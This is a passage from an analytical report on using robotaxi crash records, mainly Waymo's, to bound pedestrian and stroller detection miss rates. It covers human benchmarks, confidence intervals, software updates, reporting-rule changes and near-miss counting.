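Teoh and colleagues wanted to count only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes that operators of automated vehicles had filed with the federal government, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of them. The results for Waymo's 50 million driverless miles are:

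| Road user involved | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's rate relative to the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

The overall rate is clearly lower than the human rate, but the other three rows are inconclusive. The interval for cyclists runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Yet Waymo's own researchers found a significant reduction for all three groups, using data from only slightly more driving.

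Much of the disagreement comes from the estimates of human crash rates. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have an injury crash with a cyclist every 4.2 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers have a police-reported crash with a cyclist only every 20 million miles. At the IIHS rates, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven injury crashes with pedestrians are still clearly fewer than 23, but its lower counts for cyclists (nine) and motorcyclists (eight) could be due to chance.

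This version of the comparison is probably biased against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas, including suburbs where cyclists may be scarce, and did not correct for unreported human crashes. The San Francisco area accounted for 12% of their human miles but 30% of Waymo's. Waymo's adjustment is right in principle, and the reduction for cyclists is probably real. The estimated size of that reduction depends on how well the adjustment matches the streets Waymo drives on, whereas the reduction for pedestrians holds with either benchmark.

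Empty cars also lower the total number of injuries. Nobody was inside 48% of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. This matters less for crashes involving strollers, since the people most at risk are outside the car.

### The missing denominator

To turn crashes into a miss rate, a team needs to know how many strollers the fleet met and how often a miss leads to a crash. A crash record contains neither number. Suppose that none of Waymo's injury crashes involved a stroller. The upper bound on such crashes would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the corresponding bound on the miss rate would depend almost entirely on two guesses:

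| Strollers met | If 1 miss in 10 causes an injury crash | If 1 in 100 does | If 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 0.0011% | 0.011% | 0.11% |
| One per 1,000 miles | 0.011% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| One per 10,000 miles | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% |

The same clean record could therefore support a target of 0.1% by a wide margin, or be consistent with a detector that misses one stroller in nine. Most misses probably cause no crash, because the stroller is on the pavement, another sensor detects it, or the person pushing it stops.

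Neither Waymo's crash tables nor those of Teoh and colleagues separate strollers or wheelchair users from other pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues left out crashes with electric scooters and similar devices because they could not identify them in police data.

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, but could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

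Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for conclusions that don't require mileage data. One method uses rear-end crashes. If a car's chance of being hit from behind depends only on how far it drives, the number of times it is hit can stand in for mileage. For every 100 serious crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended an automated one, there were only about 12 in which the automated vehicle rear-ended another, with an interval of 5 to 23. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The method has no obvious counterpart for strollers, because they hardly ever hit cars from behind.

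Jang also compared the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. A share can fall because another type of crash has become more common, so this comparison cannot show whether a fleet is safe. For the same reason, an operator's low share of crashes with wheelchair users is not enough to show that its vehicles are safe around them.

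### Changes in software, streets and rules

Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. The company groups them because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part. It also points out that most of the miles are recent, with about 79% dating from after January 2025. Grouping is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety. But a claim about the current version also needs an argument that the update didn't make the software less safe, as is the case when a team reuses old test results.

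A bad software version can easily go unnoticed. Waymo has averaged one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles. If an update made these crashes five times as frequent and the company replaced it after ten million miles, there would be a 28% chance that no such crash had occurred under that update. An update that made the car worse only at detecting wheelchair users would almost certainly not show up in the crash record.

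The rules for counting crashes also changed. Until June 2025, operators had to report any contact that caused damage. Since then, they need not report a crash with less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries if another vehicle ran into theirs. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it stopped comparing minor crashes with those of human drivers because no human data follow the same rule. The change does not affect injury crashes, but in October 2024 Waymo widened its definition of an injury crash and introduced the adjustment for where its cars drive.

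The streets Waymo drives on are not a random sample either. Its comparison covers five metropolitan areas, excludes freeways and contains hardly any snow, so it can't bound the failure rate for strollers in snow. The company adjusts its benchmark for location but lacks the human mileage data to adjust for time of day. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The president of IIHS accordingly called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

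### Counting the misses that hurt nobody

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a fleet records them faster. If near misses with strollers were 100 times as common as injury crashes, the 875 million miles in the earlier example would fall to fewer than nine million. But the operator would need to know how often human drivers have such near misses, and that the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same for its cars as for human drivers.

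The closest published example is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles, mostly with a test driver at the wheel. When the driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. Including the simulated events raised the number of contacts with pedestrians or cyclists from one to three. In all three, the car had stopped and the person ran into its right side at low speed. The car struck no pedestrian or cyclist in the real or simulated events, so the upper bound on the rate of such strikes is about one per two million miles.

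A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its operator must look for other signs of trouble, such as hard braking or a late swerve. These reveal late detection of a stroller only if the stroller was in the car's way. If the car passes a stroller on the pavement without detecting it, nothing unusual happens and the log stays empty. The log also contains no count of the strollers the car detected in time.

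Comparing detections with later sensor data could supply counts of both misses and detections. Suppose the car first reports a stroller when it is 10 metres away. A program can later trace the stroller back through earlier frames of the recording, perhaps to 40 metres. The encounter counts as a miss if the car first reported the stroller too late to brake in time. Every other stroller that the program traces counts as a detection, and people can check the doubtful cases.

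If a fleet of Waymo's size meets one stroller per 1,000 miles, it needs about three million miles to reach the 2,995 encounters that a 0.1% target requires. At Waymo's spring 2026 pace, that would take less than six days. The operator would have to count repeated meetings with the same stroller only once, or at least report them separately. No operator appears to have published such a count for strollers or any other road user.

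The method works best for late detections. It cannot count a stroller that neither the car nor the later program recognises, a problem with any machine-made labels. People could search a random sample of recordings, but they would have to review about three million miles of footage to find 3,000 strollers. The operator might instead ask parents to record where they walk with a stroller, then look up the moments when one of its cars passed them. That search would not depend on a detector, though the parents who volunteer might not be typical.

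### Fleet records beside test sets

A fleet record contains cases in their real proportions, at least on the streets and at the times the fleet operates. A test set can only imitate that mix, but its owner knows how many strollers it contains, can run each new version of the detector on all of them, and finds the misses before anyone is at risk.

Crashes provide evidence only after someone has been in danger. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to end both companies' programmes. One crash can expose an important fault, just as one miss can reject a strict target, but supporting a claim of safety takes hundreds of millions of uneventful miles.

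The record also measures the whole vehicle, including its sensors, planning, brakes and the remote staff who advise it. That is the right thing to measure for the public, but it reveals much less about the detector. In the IIHS study, automated vehicles struck the other road user in only three of 20 collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders, so most of those crashes need not involve a missed detection. A camera could also miss many strollers without causing a crash if the lidar nearly always found them. If the operator later removed the lidar, the fleet's earlier good crash record would not show that the camera could detect strollers reliably by itself.
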